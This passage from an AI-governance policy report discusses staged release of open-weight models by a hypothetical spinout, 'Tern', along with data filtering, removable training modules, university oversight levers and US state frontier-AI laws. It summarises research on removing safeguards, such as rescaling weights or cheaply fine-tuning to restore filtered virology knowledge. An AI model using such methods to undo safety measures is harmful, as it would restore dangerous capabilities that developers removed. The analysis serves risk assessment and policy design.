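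Later results conflict on how much the missing data contributes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that rescaling the weights in a way that took little compute and left the model's answers unchanged could erase the filtered model's apparent advantage. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better protection by also training a model to do worse on medical text while it learned everything else. Restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Twenty times $50 is still only $1,000, although the two experiments used different models and subjects.

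For a spinout that makes biological models, the closest evidence comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 at most. Reviewers should therefore treat data filtering only as an obstacle to casual misuse.

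### Training modules that a lab can remove

Filtering training data takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to put each sensitive subject in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. The developer could then give vetted users the full model and everyone else a version without those parts.

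Each layer of the network has a large core and several small modules, one for each subject. The core and the virology module process texts about virology together, but the module always learns from them, while the core learns only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, so deleting the module removes that knowledge. The approach builds on earlier work. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for example, reserved part of a network for a dangerous subject and set that part to zero after training.

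In a model with 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues tested four modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The approach took a fifth of the computing needed to train five separately filtered models. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

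The method worked better than filtering when half the training text had no subject label, as some text in a real collection would not be labelled. On the subjects meant to be removed, filtered models did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The modular model did as well as one that had completed 60%, so much of the knowledge remained.

Tern could use such a module for exploit-writing, but it would have to repeat its attack on the version without the module. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, which is different from practising attacks. They tested removal against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know what happens in post-training, the stage in which GLM-5.3 became so much better at exploits.

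### What a university can require

Tern adopted its procedure willingly, but a real company might need pressure from its university. The university has five ways to apply it, most of which weaken once the company trains new models with its own money.

| Source of influence | Real example | Once the company pays for its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Technology licence | In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to Harvard and MIT, licensed gene editing to Monsanto but ruled out uses such as sterile seeds | The conditions cover only work that uses the licensed technology |
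| Shareholding | Stanford received Google shares in return for a licence to its founders' search method, and sold them in 2005 for $336 million | The university keeps its shares, but new investors shrink its stake |
| Grant conditions | Federal safety guidelines covered the experiments that Genentech paid for at a California university | They lapse if the company takes no grants |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | US universities must manage the financial interests of scientists with federal health grants | They bind the professor, and only while the professor stays |
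| Research review committee | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review holds back certain AI grants until researchers have addressed possible harms to society | It has no authority over the company unless a contract provides it |

A licence seems the most direct way for a university to restrict how a lab uses its technology, but it works only while the lab needs that technology. The Broad Institute could forbid particular uses in its licence terms, and Monsanto needed the technology enough to accept them. Tern wrote new training code for its third model, so it could give up the university's licence and no longer be bound by its conditions. A university can ask for a promise that covers all future models, perhaps in return for a lower fee, but it should put that promise in an agreement that stays in force after the licence ends.

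An ordinary shareholding won't do that either. If Tern raises money three times and new investors take 20% of the company each time, the university's 5% falls to about 2.6% (5% × 0.8³). A golden share, which carries a veto over specified decisions however small the stake, would last longer. Investors would probably dislike it, though less if it covered only the release of weights above the trigger. The university has the best chance of getting one when it first grants the licence, before the company has other backers.

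Under conflict-of-interest rules, a professor usually needs the university's permission to help run a company, so the university could also make that permission depend on a release review. Tsinghua could in principle ask this of Tang Jie, but a founder can resign from the university, and the rest of the company's staff have no obligations to it.

Universities have a stake in these decisions because a valuable spinout earns them money and prestige, and a strict review might drive the next founder elsewhere. In late 2025, a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against New York's AI safety bill, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). A university that holds shares in a company should therefore not choose all of that company's reviewers.

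### Which spinouts the state laws miss

State laws are unlikely to fill the gap, because they apply mainly to very large developers. California's law requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

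All three laws define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They place heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the first two laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same thresholds for the third.

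| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Trains only models below the computing threshold | None of the frontier duties, however dangerous the models are |
| Above the computing threshold, but with revenue of $500 million or less | Basic duties; in Illinois, a transparency report and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Above both thresholds | Heavier duties too; in Illinois, published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and independent audits |
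| University doing academic research | Exempt in New York, but not in California |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describe the Illinois duties.

A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token. If Tern trained its 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, it would use about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used nearly 18,000 times less compute than the threshold. Specialised biological models can therefore fall far below these laws' threshold even if they could help someone design a pathogen.

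New York's law also excludes distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A spinout could make a capable model this way without being covered by the law. The revenue threshold doesn't exempt DeepMind, because Google's revenue counts too.

Size thresholds spare small companies paperwork they can hardly afford, and most small models don't need a safety framework. But computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger for a company that specialises in one risky skill. A trigger based on what the model can do, like Tern's, would cover such a company without burdening other small companies.

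### Objections to staging

Some defenders of open models fear that staged release would mostly protect large closed companies. Those companies already have servers, lawyers and paying customers, so a rule that delays open-weight releases does them little harm. It could also let them decide who may use the best models. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

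Tern's procedure reduces this problem by releasing models below the trigger immediately and letting the company earn money from those above it through hosted access. Public funding for reviewers and servers would help companies poorer than Tern. Vetting would still favour well-known organisations in rich countries, and a volunteer in Lagos who maintains an important program might struggle to prove that they do. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help such people, but open weights would help them more.

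Scientists also object that they can't properly check a model they can't download. Hosted access is a poor substitute if the company can change the model halfway through a study or cut off a critic's access. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available.

A sandbox addresses some of this if the company freezes the version that researchers study and lets someone else decide who gets access. Labs can also withhold only part of a project. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the text on biological threats that they had filtered out, so others could repeat the attacks without receiving a ready-made collection of that text. Scientists would still lose some freedom to try unplanned experiments, and reviewers should weigh that loss when they consider a refusal.

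A competitor may publish a similar model anyway, which is the hardest objection for a single company to answer. Tern would have given up publicity and users for a delay of perhaps a few months. The delay still has some value if defenders use it, as the developers who repaired 112 flaws did. Shevlane and Dafoe's reply to the students who copied GPT-2 also applies here, since all labs will publish if each expects the others to.

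A competitor's release does change the facts, though, so Tern's reviewers should meet again after one. They should ask whether Tern's model is cheaper to run, easier to modify or better at some kind of attack than the competitor's. Tern's model has only 30 billion parameters, so it could run on far cheaper hardware than GLM-5.3 needs.
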